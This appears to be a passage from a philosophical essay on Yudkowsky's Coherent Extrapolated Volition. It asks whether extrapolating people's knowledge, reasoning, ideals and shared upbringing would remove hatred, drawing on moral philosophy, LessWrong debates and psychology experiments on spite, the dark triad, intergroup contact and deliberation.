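Critics have attacked several steps of this argument. As the encyclopedia notes, something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself, so Caligula may need the power to choose without having to value it. Even if he values his own, he may ask why that commits him to valuing his victims'. Korsgaard answers that some principles are built into choosing, so anyone who rejects them isn't fully acting. But this would show only that Caligula falls short of a standard of rational agency. The AI is predicting what he would want, and he may not care whether he meets that standard.

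Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, asks which principles people who depend on one another could all adopt. They couldn't all adopt a principle of destroying one another's ability to act, which rules out coercion and injury. This works well for people who have to justify themselves to each other, but a man thinking alone doesn't have to, even if he becomes more intelligent. Some philosophers closer to Hume reach a similar position. James Lenman wants to rule out torture for fun by having people deliberate together, and he treats Caligula as a political failure rather than a failure of reflection. Dale Dorsey thinks the immoralist's mistake is social dysfunction rather than incoherence. Both in effect concede that private reasoning won't reform the immoralist.

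Another hope is that everyone's desires would converge if they all reasoned well enough. Michael Smith defends this view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks good deliberation makes a person's desires more unified by finding general desires that explain and support the particular ones. It seems this could rid a man of a hatred for only red-haired people, because nothing else in his values explains why hair colour should matter. But malicious desires can also be unusually unified, as Caligula's were, and the man could make his own more unified by hating everyone.

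In later work, Street suggests that every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss, and that the best answer may be an ethics of compassion drawn from Buddhism. If she is right, even Caligula might have a reason to change, since he too can lose what he loves. But he would have to identify with a point of view that belongs to no one in particular, and it isn't clear that he would want to.

Yudkowsky designed CEV so that it wouldn't matter who was right about this. If some chain of moral logic would convince any human who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolated people would follow it and CEV would act on the result. He doesn't expect that to happen. According to Arbital, it is also unlikely that all human beings have the same moral questions built into them.

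### Experiments on delay and spite

Economists have tested how a short pause affects the wish to get even. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so he gives up money to punish a stingy proposer. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but between 60% and 80% after a delay of about ten minutes.

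Other experiments have not reliably reproduced this. Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg (2001), in *Emotions, Rejections, and Cooling Off in the Ultimatum Game*, made players wait an hour and found no effect on rejections. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), in *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, ran a large internet experiment and found that a 24-hour wait reduced rejections when players were dividing lottery tickets, but not cash.

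Even the positive result is ambiguous. A player who accepts a low offer after ten minutes may have stopped being angry, or he may still be angry but have remembered that he wants the money. In the second case, he gives up revenge only because it would cost him money, and a superintelligence could offer him revenge without that cost.

It also matters whether thinking or the passage of time removes the anger. Yudkowsky describes a week spent thinking, and a simulated week could include or omit the ordinary fading of anger. If the AI speeds up only the reasoning, the angry man goes through a week's worth of arguments in the mood he started with.

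In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2009) studied whether people harm others even without a reason for revenge. They gave pairs of players money and let each destroy some of the other's, although neither gained anything by it. When players had no retaliation to fear, they destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2011) charged players a small fee for destroying money. About a quarter did so when a random loss could hide their part in it, compared with fewer than a tenth when it couldn't. Envy or boredom may explain some of this, and destroying a little money in a laboratory is much less serious than torture. Still, the results suggest that petty spite is common when it can go undetected.

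These games did not test whether players would have been kinder with more time to think. *The Cognitive Basis of Social Behavior* (Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González, 2015) provides the nearest evidence. In two studies, people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to help others at little or no cost to themselves, while less reflective people more often made spiteful or strictly egalitarian choices. This is mildly encouraging for the clause, but the studies compare different people, and reflective people may be kinder for reasons unrelated to reflection.

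*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) reports a more worrying result, that skill with numbers seemed to increase partisanship when the question was political. The experiment involved 1,111 Americans, some of whom saw a table of results from a made-up trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. More patients got better with the cream, but a larger share got better without it (84%, against 75%), and participants who were good with numbers were more likely to see this. Other participants saw the same figures presented as data on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read that table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for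 less numerate partisans.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) cast doubt on this in a later replication, *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*. So it would be wrong to assume that cleverer people are generally better at fooling themselves. But the replication doesn't show that cleverness makes people kinder, and by this stage of CEV the extrapolated person already has the facts right.

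### How neutral is better thinking?

To implement the seemingly uncontroversial instruction to "think faster", a designer has to decide what counts as thinking well. Greif shows how quickly this becomes a moral choice. When two of a person's values conflict, Street gives priority to the more strongly held one. Greif replies that a smoker who puts his cigarettes ahead of his health, although he cares more about his health, may be valuing badly but is still valuing. The rule that the stronger value takes priority is therefore an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the concept of valuing.

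The rule for resolving conflicts between a person's values is also unclear. Greif describes a closeted lesbian whose sexuality conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and her belief that homosexuality is wrong. If the strongest value wins, her sexuality prevails. If the weaker values are added together, they may outweigh her sexuality, and the AI would conclude that she wants to be rid of it. The same choice arises for a man with one strong hatred and a dozen weaker, decent values. Adding up the weaker values might protect the people he hates, but the designer would have to apply the same rule to the woman. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that there may be no answer when the two sides are equally strong.

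Mistakes can also build up over a long chain of reasoning. In another of Greif's examples, a person wrongly concludes that one of his values doesn't fit with the rest and drops it. He then judges each remaining value against the others, makes a second mistake, and ends up with quite different reasons than he would have had otherwise. A hater who talked himself out of pity early on could reason flawlessly from then on and still become steadily worse. Repeated runs, like those that vary the order of the facts, could show whether he lost his pity by accident.

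A designer who wants to stay neutral can correct little more than haste, contradiction and plans that defeat their own purpose. These corrections remove rash hatreds and many confused ones, but a sadist still wants to hurt people and can now plan it better, and someone whose desire to punish is consistent can now defend it better.

A stricter test would treat any commitment that no argument could shake as a failure of reasoning. It would exclude Breivik's hatred of Muslims, but also the hatred of slavery held by John Brown, the American abolitionist who killed supporters of slavery and died for his cause. Katsafanas counts Brown as a fanatic with a just aim. To keep Brown's hatred while discarding Breivik's, the designer would have to judge what each man was fighting for.

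## Being the people we wish we were

Correcting someone's facts and reasoning won't remove a hatred that doesn't depend on mistakes in either. The clause "were more the people we wished we were" also lets the AI change his character, in whatever direction he would choose. Any hope that CEV will remove hatred rests mainly on this clause. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who calls everyone else "no-good rotten bastards" and asks why their volitions would be any better. He replies that the critic must be comparing people with a picture of something nicer, and that this picture came from a human mind. Extrapolation is his guess at how to get that picture from everyone else's mind too.

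### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky starts with a case in which Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. He says that killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not be helping Fred. He adds that he would refuse to kill Steve anyway, because he doesn't have to help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics, but the question here is only whether the murder would count as help. Steve's interests play no part in that test, so only Fred's own psychology can protect Steve.

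In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. The AI reads Fred's mind and finds that he believes, at least in words, that hatred is never a good reason to kill. He also hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, an idea from his people's worldview. The AI predicts that this hope will get stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth.

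Next the AI looks at how Fred reached his decision. It finds that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that his reason about protecting other people is a rationalisation. Finally, the AI works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would give up the plan and be horrified at the man he used to be.

Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He calls this a medium-distance volition, meaning that Fred would agree only after a long education, though the conclusion would then seem obvious to him. Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely edit their own minds, they would treat Fred's later horror much like his disappointment at an empty box, and would call the distance short.

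Fred's horror seems to be the strongest evidence here, but it isn't enough on its own, because almost any strong attachment looks foolish to someone who has lost it. If the AI shrank a father's love for his daughter, he might regret the career he gave up for her, but nobody would conclude that he had never really wanted to raise her. The AI may shrink Fred's hatred because Fred wishes it gone, while the father doesn't wish to lose his love.

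The other details help show whether Fred's hope of hating nobody is genuine. If that hope had vanished along with his belief in the celestial beings, it would have been part of the myth. If he only professed it to look good, it would probably not have deepened over the years. And if Steve did hurt people and Fred really cared about that, Fred would still have a reason to stop him after the hatred faded, though a superintelligence could do that without killing anyone.

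Now suppose Fred hates Steve, knows it, and thinks hatred is an excellent reason to kill. Steve is in the same danger as before, but this Fred has no wish that would justify reducing his hatred.

### A standard that comes from the person

Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are, and "humane" for what, being human, they wish they were. His definition doesn't assume that people wish to be kinder, although "humane" ordinarily means compassionate. If a man wishes he were more ruthless, the clause extrapolates him as more ruthless. Yudkowsky writes that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", then adds, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." He guesses that most people want to be better, because the wish seems culturally universal, but he calls this worthless reasoning from intuition. He also worries that only 20% of people might care about niceness.

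A designer could avoid the worry by telling the AI to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. Yudkowsky declines to do this because the designer's preference for compassion is itself the kind of judgement that extrapolation is supposed to find in people.

Yudkowsky also rules out asking what people would want if they were wiser or kinder. The AI would first need to know what "wiser" means, and it can learn that only from people as they are now. He illustrates this with the nonsense word "flongy". You can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because you would need the definition first.

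The AI can, however, ask what a person would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, since it can make those changes without a definition of wisdom. It then imagines him as wiser in that sense, asks him again, and repeats this until his answer settles, tracking how far the imagined person has moved from the real one. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of the current self, and says the volition at the top can't lift the person up "like a skyhook."

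With more knowledge, Fred might give up celestial beings but still say that a wise man isn't ruled by hatred. The AI would then imagine him with less hatred, and this calmer Fred might add that a wise man tries to understand his enemies. Once he understood Steve, he might no longer see him as an enemy. Nobody would have told Fred at any stage what wisdom is.

Small steps can also lead somewhere terrible. In a thought experiment well known on LessWrong, Gandhi accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly less opposed to murder, which makes him slightly more willing to take the next one. A contributor to the 2026 debate about habryka's post applied this to self-improvement. Someone might make himself a little more resistant to blackmail, then a little more willing to trade one person's good against another's, and after a million sensible adjustments end up a psychopath and be glad of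 it. This psychopath no longer wants to change, so the AI can't screen him out by checking whether his answer has settled.

### The man who campaigns against green shoes

Fred is wrong about his own motives as well as about celestial beings, and the later version of the clause concentrates on mistakes about motives. In Arbital's example, a man believes he is campaigning for a legal ban on green shoes out of goodwill. If he could read a printout of all the emotions at work in him, he would see a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind about the ban.

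The printout gives him only a fact about himself, which changes his mind because he already thinks bitterness is a bad reason for a law. A man who thinks people in green shoes deserve all the bitterness they get would not change his mind after reading the same printout. He might even act on his bitterness with more energy, since he would no longer have to hide it.

The example also deals only with the ban and leaves the bitterness in place. If the campaigner objects only to basing laws on bitterness, he may still enjoy watching someone in green shoes slip on the ice. Fred, however, wants to be free of hatred altogether, so the AI has grounds for removing his hatred as well as his plan.

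Much real hatred resembles the campaign against green shoes. People explain it as concern for safety or decency and believe their own explanation. Seeing themselves accurately could help such people a good deal, even without retraining their feelings, but it does nothing for people who hate openly and approve of their hatred.

### The same steps in reverse

Suppose a prison guard decides to let a captive escape because he pities him, but rationalises the decision by saying that the captive costs too much to feed. The AI reads his mind and finds that he believes pity is never a good reason to spare an enemy, and that he hopes to become a soldier who feels none, a hope that grows stronger over the years. If the AI imagines him with less pity, he gives up the plan and is ashamed of having been so soft. By the reasoning that protected Steve, the guard's volition does not include letting the captive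 go.

Some real people have had ideals like this. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett examined three consciences to see what happens when sympathy conflicts with a bad morality. One belonged to Heinrich Himmler, who led the SS and commanded the Nazi concentration camps. In a 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler spoke of what it meant to see hundreds of corpses side by side and praised his men for enduring it while remaining decent. Bennett concludes that Himmler did feel sympathy but suppressed it because he thought duty required him to, and that the conflict made him physically ill.

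Himmler described his ideal as staying decent while carrying out the killing. If he meant it, making him more the man he wished he were might leave his pity intact and make him better at overriding it, in which case his victims would be no safer than if he felt no pity.

Himmler's ideal of hardness, though, depended on false beliefs about race and about a Jewish threat to Germany. The clause about knowing more would correct those beliefs, and he might then see no need to be hard. The guard is a purer example than Himmler if he admires hardness for its own sake.

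Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn has the opposite problem to Himmler's. He is helping Jim escape from slavery, but the slaveholding society that raised him has taught him that this is wrong. He can't bring himself to turn Jim in, and he blames his own weakness. By Huck's own standards, a better Huck would have handed Jim over. He reckons that he would feel just as bad if he did right, so he gives up on being good and decides to do whatever comes handiest.

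Huck Finn wishes he were a good boy, and he thinks a good boy would turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. An AI that made Huck more the person he wished he were might therefore have sent Jim back. It could tell Huck more about Jim's life, which might change his idea of what a good boy does. But if the clause about knowledge covers only facts, the AI couldn't just tell him that slavery is wrong.

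A rule that nobody may wish away his own sympathy might protect Jim and the captive, but sympathy can also conflict with good moralities. Bennett, who uses "sympathy" to mean "every sort of fellow-feeling", says so in a passage quoted in *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a short reply to him. A surgeon may wish that she flinched less when she cuts, and a judge may wish that he didn't go easier on defendants who remind him of his son. Both want some fellow-feeling to affect them less, and most of us would approve.

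To allow these wishes and block the guard's, a designer would have to judge what each person wants the hardness for. Bennett admits that when he calls a morality bad, he can only mean that it is one "whose principles I deeply disapprove of". That is enough for his essay, because he can expect his readers to share the disapproval, but a designer who aims at neutrality can't rely on that disapproval in the same way.

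The clause therefore affects the reluctant hater and the punisher differently. Following the reluctant hater's ideal removes his hatred, but following the punisher's would remove his pity, because his ideal calls for suffering and his pity opposes it. Bennett's remaining example, the eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards, preached that God would torment sinners forever and would not pity them. Someone who accepts this but shudders when he pictures hell may see the shudder as a failing and want to lose it, in which case the AI would make him more certain of his belief.

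Learning that God doesn't exist might not help either. A commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* pointed out that if a superintelligence carries out a person's extrapolated wishes, that person has in effect become a god. If he has always believed that a god has the right to send people to hell, he could keep that belief and apply it to himself.

### Whether learning or self-control comes first

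In Fred's case, the AI checks his hope against the facts before acting on it. Another contributor to the LessWrong debate used Hitler as an example to ask what would happen if a person gained control over his own values before he learned much. If Hitler gained perfect knowledge first, he might learn that the things he blamed on Jews had other causes, feel embarrassed and stop being an antisemite. If he gained control over his values first, he might realise that learning could change them, and so make his Nazi ideals permanent before he learned anything that threatened them. He could then learn the same facts and remain a Nazi.

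Learning before changing oneself seems the better order, but the contributor saw a difficulty with it. Someone who knows everything but reasons badly may explain away whatever he dislikes, so he needs to improve his reasoning first, which is already a way of changing himself.

Several people replied that locking in one's values is a mistake an informed person would avoid. One of them thought it a strange thing to want, and expected that anyone who could consult a superintelligence would at least do so before making an irreversible change to their own mind. Even someone who cares nothing for others wants to keep living and having new thoughts. As the fear and scarcity that shaped their habits recede, some of those thoughts may lead them to care about other people.

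Another reply was that it makes no sense to lock in a hatred that serves some further purpose. If Hitler hated Jews because he believed they were harming Germany, making the hatred permanent would not advance his goals for Germany, and would hinder them once the belief turned out to be false. Someone else argued that learning and self-modification can't be separated, because learning that your spouse has been cheating changes you whether or not you planned to. On this view, a Hitler who shields himself from the truth about his hatred has not yet reached his extrapolated volition.

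These are good replies where the hatred is a means to something else, or where the person values an open mind. But the first contributor answered that some religious people might lock in their faith so that they could never lose it. As a safeguard, the same contributor would also want a future self who ended up with a universe full of torture chambers to be reset to the present self and made to think again. Other participants suggested trial periods, in which a person tries out a change, returns to his old self, and decides from a record of the trial whether to make it permanent. This would serve both Fred and Gandhi well. But a punisher who read the record of a merciful version of himself would probably conclude that he had lost his sense of justice, and refuse the change.

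The hardest case in the debate is a man with an overwhelming urge to keep his enemy Bob in pain. If he sees the urge as a problem and would be glad of treatment, he is a reluctant hater. But if the urge feels like part of who he is, he will notice that losing it would leave Bob in less pain, which gives him reason to make sure he never loses it. He has made no error about the facts or the means, so a superintelligent adviser could only help him lock in the urge more securely. The claim that informed people avoid locking in their values therefore fails for some of the people for whom it matters most.

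The argument so far assumes that the hater controls how his own mind changes, as the later wording allows. In the 2004 procedure the AI runs the extrapolation, so he may not get a chance to lock anything in place partway through. But the AI still has to ask which of his desires he wants counted before it works out what kind of AI he would want. If it asks a Nazi as he is today, he can answer that his hatred counts and his pity doesn't, but he may answer differently if it asks him after he has learned more.

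Yudkowsky would accept a procedure that tried a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement, as long as it looked only for agreement and made few attempts.

Another reply in the debate was that CEV doesn't have to pick an order. The AI could try every order, as it could with the order in which a hater learns the facts, and see how much the results differ. Somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give the branches where Hitler ends up harmless and those where he stays a Nazi.

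### Whether callous people want to change

One participant in the debate thought that people who could modify themselves would keep the character they already had. Good people would use the power to stay good, and people who don't care about others would see no reason to start caring. Psychologists have gathered some evidence on this, but only about people as they are now.

Nathan Hudson, a psychologist at Southern Methodist University, studied the *dark triad* of narcissism, psychopathy (marked by callousness) and Machiavellianism (the tendency to manipulate and exploit others). More than 460 students, with an average age of 20, rated how much they wanted to change these and other traits. They then received tasks meant to help them make those changes, and answered questions about their traits weekly for four months. According to SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality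 traits*, most high scorers did not want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, and most wanted to become more Machiavellian. If the AI acted on these wishes as stated, it would leave the callous students callous and make the manipulative ones more manipulative.

Hudson is more hopeful about very Machiavellian people than this suggests. He told IFLScience, a science news site, that he would guess they want to be nice and kind but also find manipulation useful. In that case, a superintelligence could help by making manipulation unnecessary, leaving them with the wish to be kind.

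Only the tasks aimed at agreeableness (roughly, warmth and consideration towards others) reduced all three dark traits (SMU, 2022). A student who only wanted to get on better with people could therefore become less callous without having asked for it. But the clause is about what people wish to become, so the AI can count this change only if he would welcome it.

Other researchers have found more willingness to change. They told the psychology news site PsyPost that people with elevated pathological traits, such as antagonism, report that they don't necessarily like these traits, know the traits cause them problems, and want less of them. But a man who wants to be less callous because he keeps losing jobs and friends over it could have much less reason to change if a superintelligence provided for him regardless. He would still want to change if he minded what his callousness does to other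 people.

Antagonistic people also seem to mind such traits less. In a study of how likeable people find various traits, also covered by PsyPost, callous, cynical or manipulative people were more tolerant of these qualities than others were. PsyPost reported another study in which even people who scored high on sadism or psychopathy generally considered themselves more moral than average, although this tendency was somewhat weaker in them than in narcissists and Machiavellians. Someone who believes he is better than most people may not see much to improve.

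Such a person resembles the man who campaigns against green shoes. If he saw himself accurately, he would learn that he falls short of his own standard, and could then change his behaviour or lower the standard. A LessWrong reader expected narcissists to avoid self-reflection because it is painful for them. The AI could model them as if they had reflected, but it would still have to predict what they would do with the knowledge.

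None of these studies measures endorsed malice directly. Hudson classified his students with a 27-item questionnaire, not clinical tests, and a callous undergraduate is much less malicious than a torturer. People may also say they want to be nicer because it sounds good. Yudkowsky, however, asks what people would want to want if they knew more and thought faster, so a student's refusal to change at 20 doesn't settle what his extrapolated self would choose. The studies suggest at most that the wish to be kinder is common but can't be taken for granted, and that it seems weaker in the people who most need it.

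### Which wish the AI should count

This clause helps people who disown their own hatred. They include the reluctant hater and many misinformed haters whose feelings have outlived their beliefs. A man may know that his neighbours never touched the wells, still feel his stomach turn when he meets one, and wish that it didn't. The clause about knowledge can't change that feeling, but this one can. The sadist has no such wish, so he stays as he is. The punisher may lose the pity that was holding him back.

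The clause looks neutral because each person supplies his own standard, but few people have one settled picture of who they want to be. Fred may hope to hate nobody and also admire the heroes of old stories who avenged their brothers. He might describe the person he wants to be one way at a brother's funeral and another way a year later. The designer has to tell the AI whether to use the ideal Fred feels most strongly, the one he has held longest or the one he would keep after more thought. If the designer chooses whichever ideal makes Fred kinder, the standard comes from the designer and not from Fred.

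Yudkowsky expects a person's volition to be much harder to predict when they haven't decided what kind of person they want to be, because that uncertainty can affect millions of later decisions. A firm ideal can make it easier to predict. He jokingly gives the example of someone who can't choose between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer. Cruel ideals can also be firm, so the guard who is certain that he wants to be merciless has a more predictable volition than a Fred who can't decide whether to forgive.

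People can also sincerely want to be rid of something that harms nobody. The closeted lesbian in Greif's example may wish her sexuality gone as earnestly as Fred wishes his hatred gone. Learning more may free her from that wish. If it doesn't, the clause would treat her sexuality as it treats Fred's hatred. Most people who want the AI to cure Fred would want it to leave her alone because, unlike his hatred, which endangers Steve, her sexuality endangers no one. That is a good reason, but it depends on a judgement about harm that neither she nor Fred has supplied.

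## Growing up farther together

The first three clauses change one person at a time, so the AI could apply them to a hateful man in isolation, who never has to justify his hatred to anyone or live next door to the people he hates. The clause "had grown up farther together" adds the influence of other people. Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to work out who you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", for two reasons. People influence one another in predictable ways, so a forecast that ignored this would be less accurate. Including this influence also lets the AI take account of "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", where *memetic* refers to ideas that spread from person to person.

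Yudkowsky's discussion of infants shows how much of a person comes from outside their own mind. If the AI extrapolated a six-month-old's mind on its own, it might produce a super-infant, because nothing in the baby's mind aims at becoming an adult human. That aim exists only in the baby's genes and parents. An adult hater's mind is much more complete than a baby's, but some of his decency may also depend on other people. For example, he may feel ashamed when a friend overhears him.

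Yudkowsky also thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he recalls how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus. It is hard to imagine a solitary segregationist giving up segregation just by thinking for longer. But segregationists also learned their views from other people, so social forces don't always make people nicer.

### One hater, two upbringings

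*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people's values depend so much on their circumstances that there is nothing they "really" want. A forager who longs to kill game and become chief might have been a vegetarian mathematician in another life. One commenter replied that a question is harder when its answer depends on many things, but it still has an answer.

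Suppose Ivo is a misinformed hater who has learned that arsenic, not his neighbours, poisoned the wells. He still hates the neighbours and wants to see them suffer. The AI models another fifty years of his life in which the two peoples share a school and a waterworks. He spends ten of those years repairing pumps with a neighbour called Sela, and his daughter marries her son. By the end, he is embarrassed that he ever wanted to hurt his neighbours.

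The AI then models fifty years in which Ivo's people stay on their own side of the river. Everyone there knows about the arsenic. But every autumn the village mourns those who died of the bad water, the young men compete to insult the people across the river, and nobody Ivo respects speaks well of them. At the end he still wants them to suffer, and he has taught his grandchildren to want it too.

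Ivo has the same facts and intelligence in both versions. Both old men are glad they grew up as they did, so asking them which upbringing should count won't settle the matter.

Mixing can also go badly. In a third version, Ivo works on land that the neighbours own, under a foreman who humiliates him. He sees the neighbours every day and ends up hating them more than in the version where the river separates them.

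The word "together" seems to favour some mixing. Yudkowsky writes elsewhere in the essay that he would trust the answer he'd give if he "had grown up farther with you all". But nobody can grow up with several billion people, so the AI has to choose Ivo's company. A designer must decide which of the neighbours Ivo meets, how many, on what terms and for how long.

The designer must also decide whether hostile groups may stay apart. If they may, the people who most need to meet their enemies probably never will, but forcing them together means the AI is modelling a life that Ivo's village would refuse. A LessWrong commenter suggested giving each community its own extrapolated volition, like islands in an archipelago. Another objected that this would make the separation permanent, even if people later learned something that would make them "flee in horror from it".

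### Experiments on contact

In psychology, the *contact hypothesis* is the idea that mixing between groups reduces prejudice. Gordon Allport, who set it out in 1954, thought contact would work best if the groups met as equals, shared a goal, cooperated and had the support of the authorities. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. Contact was associated with less prejudice, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, and the association also appeared in studies that didn't meet Allport's conditions.

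Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, point out that only 5% of those studies were experiments. Most were surveys, which can't show whether contact makes people tolerant or tolerant people seek contact. They found 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. The average effect was 0.39, almost as large as in the earlier studies. But effects were smaller in larger studies, and the average was only 0.016 in the three studies whose researchers had published their plan of analysis in advance. None of the experiments on racial or ethnic prejudice included anyone over 25, so they are a poor guide to a man of Ivo's age.

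Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) analysed 41 experiments that researchers had registered in advance, with 39,623 participants in total. Contact on its own reduced prejudice by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is like raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice*, a less restrictive analysis of 61 papers, found an average reduction of about 0.3 standard deviations, but also signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Lowe's figure is probably closer to the truth, since registration makes it harder to hide such results.

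Field trials show that the effect has limits. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) studied Christian footballers who had fled the Islamic State. Many in their community believed that their Muslim neighbours had been complicit in its attacks. Mousa randomly assigned the footballers' teams to receive three extra players, either all Muslim or all Christian, for a two-month league. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more willing to join a mixed team again.

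Their behaviour towards Muslim strangers did not detectably change. They were no more likely to use a voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as the other players did. But they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary. Mousa had also made contact unusually easy, because the Islamic State had driven every Muslim player from home too.

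Lowe found the same pattern more widely. Contact improved participants' attitudes and behaviour towards the people they had met more than towards the other group as a whole, in experiments that measured both. So Ivo might come to love Sela and still wish the rest of her people harm.

An AI could give Ivo far more contact than any experimenter can. In one study Lowe describes, Hindus worked either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different Muslim each day. Working with one person created closer ties, but only the participants who worked with several changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Even those participants did not change how they behaved towards Muslims in general.

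Experiments offer little evidence that more time together would help. Norwegian recruits who shared rooms with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks thought better of immigrants' work ethic, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Hungarian pupils assigned to sit beside classmates of another ethnicity for hundreds of hours showed no detectable change in discrimination or friendship. Eight weeks or a school year is very short compared with fifty years, so these results don't rule out a larger effect over a lifetime.

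The number and relative size of groups can matter too. At youth camps in West Bengal, Hindu boys on evenly split teams were less willing to play with a Muslim stranger than those on teams with two Muslims and eight Hindus. In Indonesia, a resettlement programme led to more integration in communities with many small ethnic groups than in those with a few large ones. If the same holds for the modelled valley, Ivo's feelings may depend on how many peoples live there.

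Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future programmes would make relations slightly worse, even among those that meet all of Allport's conditions. A designer who puts Ivo in a mixed school therefore can't assume it will make him kinder.

### Talking with opponents and talking with friends

People who grow up together also argue, and there is better evidence that organised argument can bring opponents closer. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The organisers randomly assigned them to moderated groups of about 13 and gave them briefings that advisers with opposing views had checked for balance. Participants could question experts who disagreed with one another. They didn't have to reach a joint verdict,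 and they gave their opinions in confidential questionnaires. A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions without taking part.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals and moved significantly closer on 20 of those. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the strictest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. Participants also came to dislike the other party much less, while the control group's policy views hardly changed.

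In some earlier events of this kind, organisers gave some people the information without the discussion, and their opinions changed little or not at all. That is encouraging for the clause because it suggests that talking to opponents has an effect that learning facts alone doesn't.

But about ten months later, participants had moved most of the way back to their old views, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. They had gone home to their usual friends and news during a bitter election campaign. A designer could have the AI simulate Ivo in permanent discussion with his neighbours, or let him go back across the river on Sunday night. The second is more realistic and would probably preserve more of his hatred.

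Ordinary conversation may push people the other way. When people who lean in one direction talk among themselves, they may come to lean further that way, which psychologists call *group polarisation*. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues contrast their findings with research that would have predicted the opposite, and note that most everyday political talk is between people who already agree. Random groups, moderators and balanced briefings make it much harder for like-minded people to push one another further. Ivo's village has none of these, so America in One Room is a poor guide to what would happen there.

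A trial in Nigeria suggests that keeping people within their own group can make them less fair to outsiders. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, studied 849 young Christian and Muslim men in a riot-prone area. Some took a 16-week computer course in mixed classes, some took it with men of their own religion, and others took no course. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in the mixed classes discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination.

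When sharing out money, though, the men from single-religion classes gave more to both groups than men who had taken no course, with a larger increase for their own. Favouring one's own group is unfair but not malicious, so this result doesn't show that separate upbringing makes people want to hurt outsiders. Lowe pooled five experiments comparing within-group contact to no programme and found no general sign that such contact increased prejudice.

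Talk among neighbours can even remove discrimination. In an experiment in Chennai, India, people who decided alone were 32% less likely to choose a transgender worker than another worker for a grocery delivery. The gap disappeared when they first discussed the decision with two neighbours they knew, apparently because most of what people said was favourable to transgender workers. Ivo's neighbours might restrain him in the same way if most of them were privately tired of the feud and somebody said so. But neither experiment tests group polarisation directly, because people who share a religion or a street don't necessarily share a hatred. The autumn gathering in Ivo's village is more dangerous than a computer class, because people go there to express hatred of the neighbours.

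### Influences not worth extrapolating

Yudkowsky lets the AI leave out some social influences. He writes that CEV "may judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating" and that it needn't search out "the most appealing trash-talk TV show". Elsewhere he says that social forces are included "if we want them to be".

He seems to leave this judgement to the extrapolated people rather than the programmers, but the upbringing of the extrapolated people will already have shaped how they judge. People who grew up on trash-talk television may think it is excellent. The AI could avoid this by asking them before it models any further growing up, but then each person would choose their company alone, as if in a padded cell. If the AI asks Ivo as he is today, he may include the autumn gathering and leave out the mixed school.

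The AI could also keep asking the question until the answers stop changing, as Yudkowsky proposes for the meaning of wisdom, but Ivo's answers could settle in two places, one on each side of the river.

It is also unclear what the AI should ask. Trash television is an easy case because many viewers would admit that they watch it without wanting it to shape them. A designer could generalize this into a rule that an influence doesn't count if the person would object to it after seeing how it worked on him. Suppose a politician started the autumn gathering to win votes and has been feeding it false stories ever since. Ivo might feel used when he found out, and the AI could then exclude the gathering's influence without deciding that hatred is wrong.

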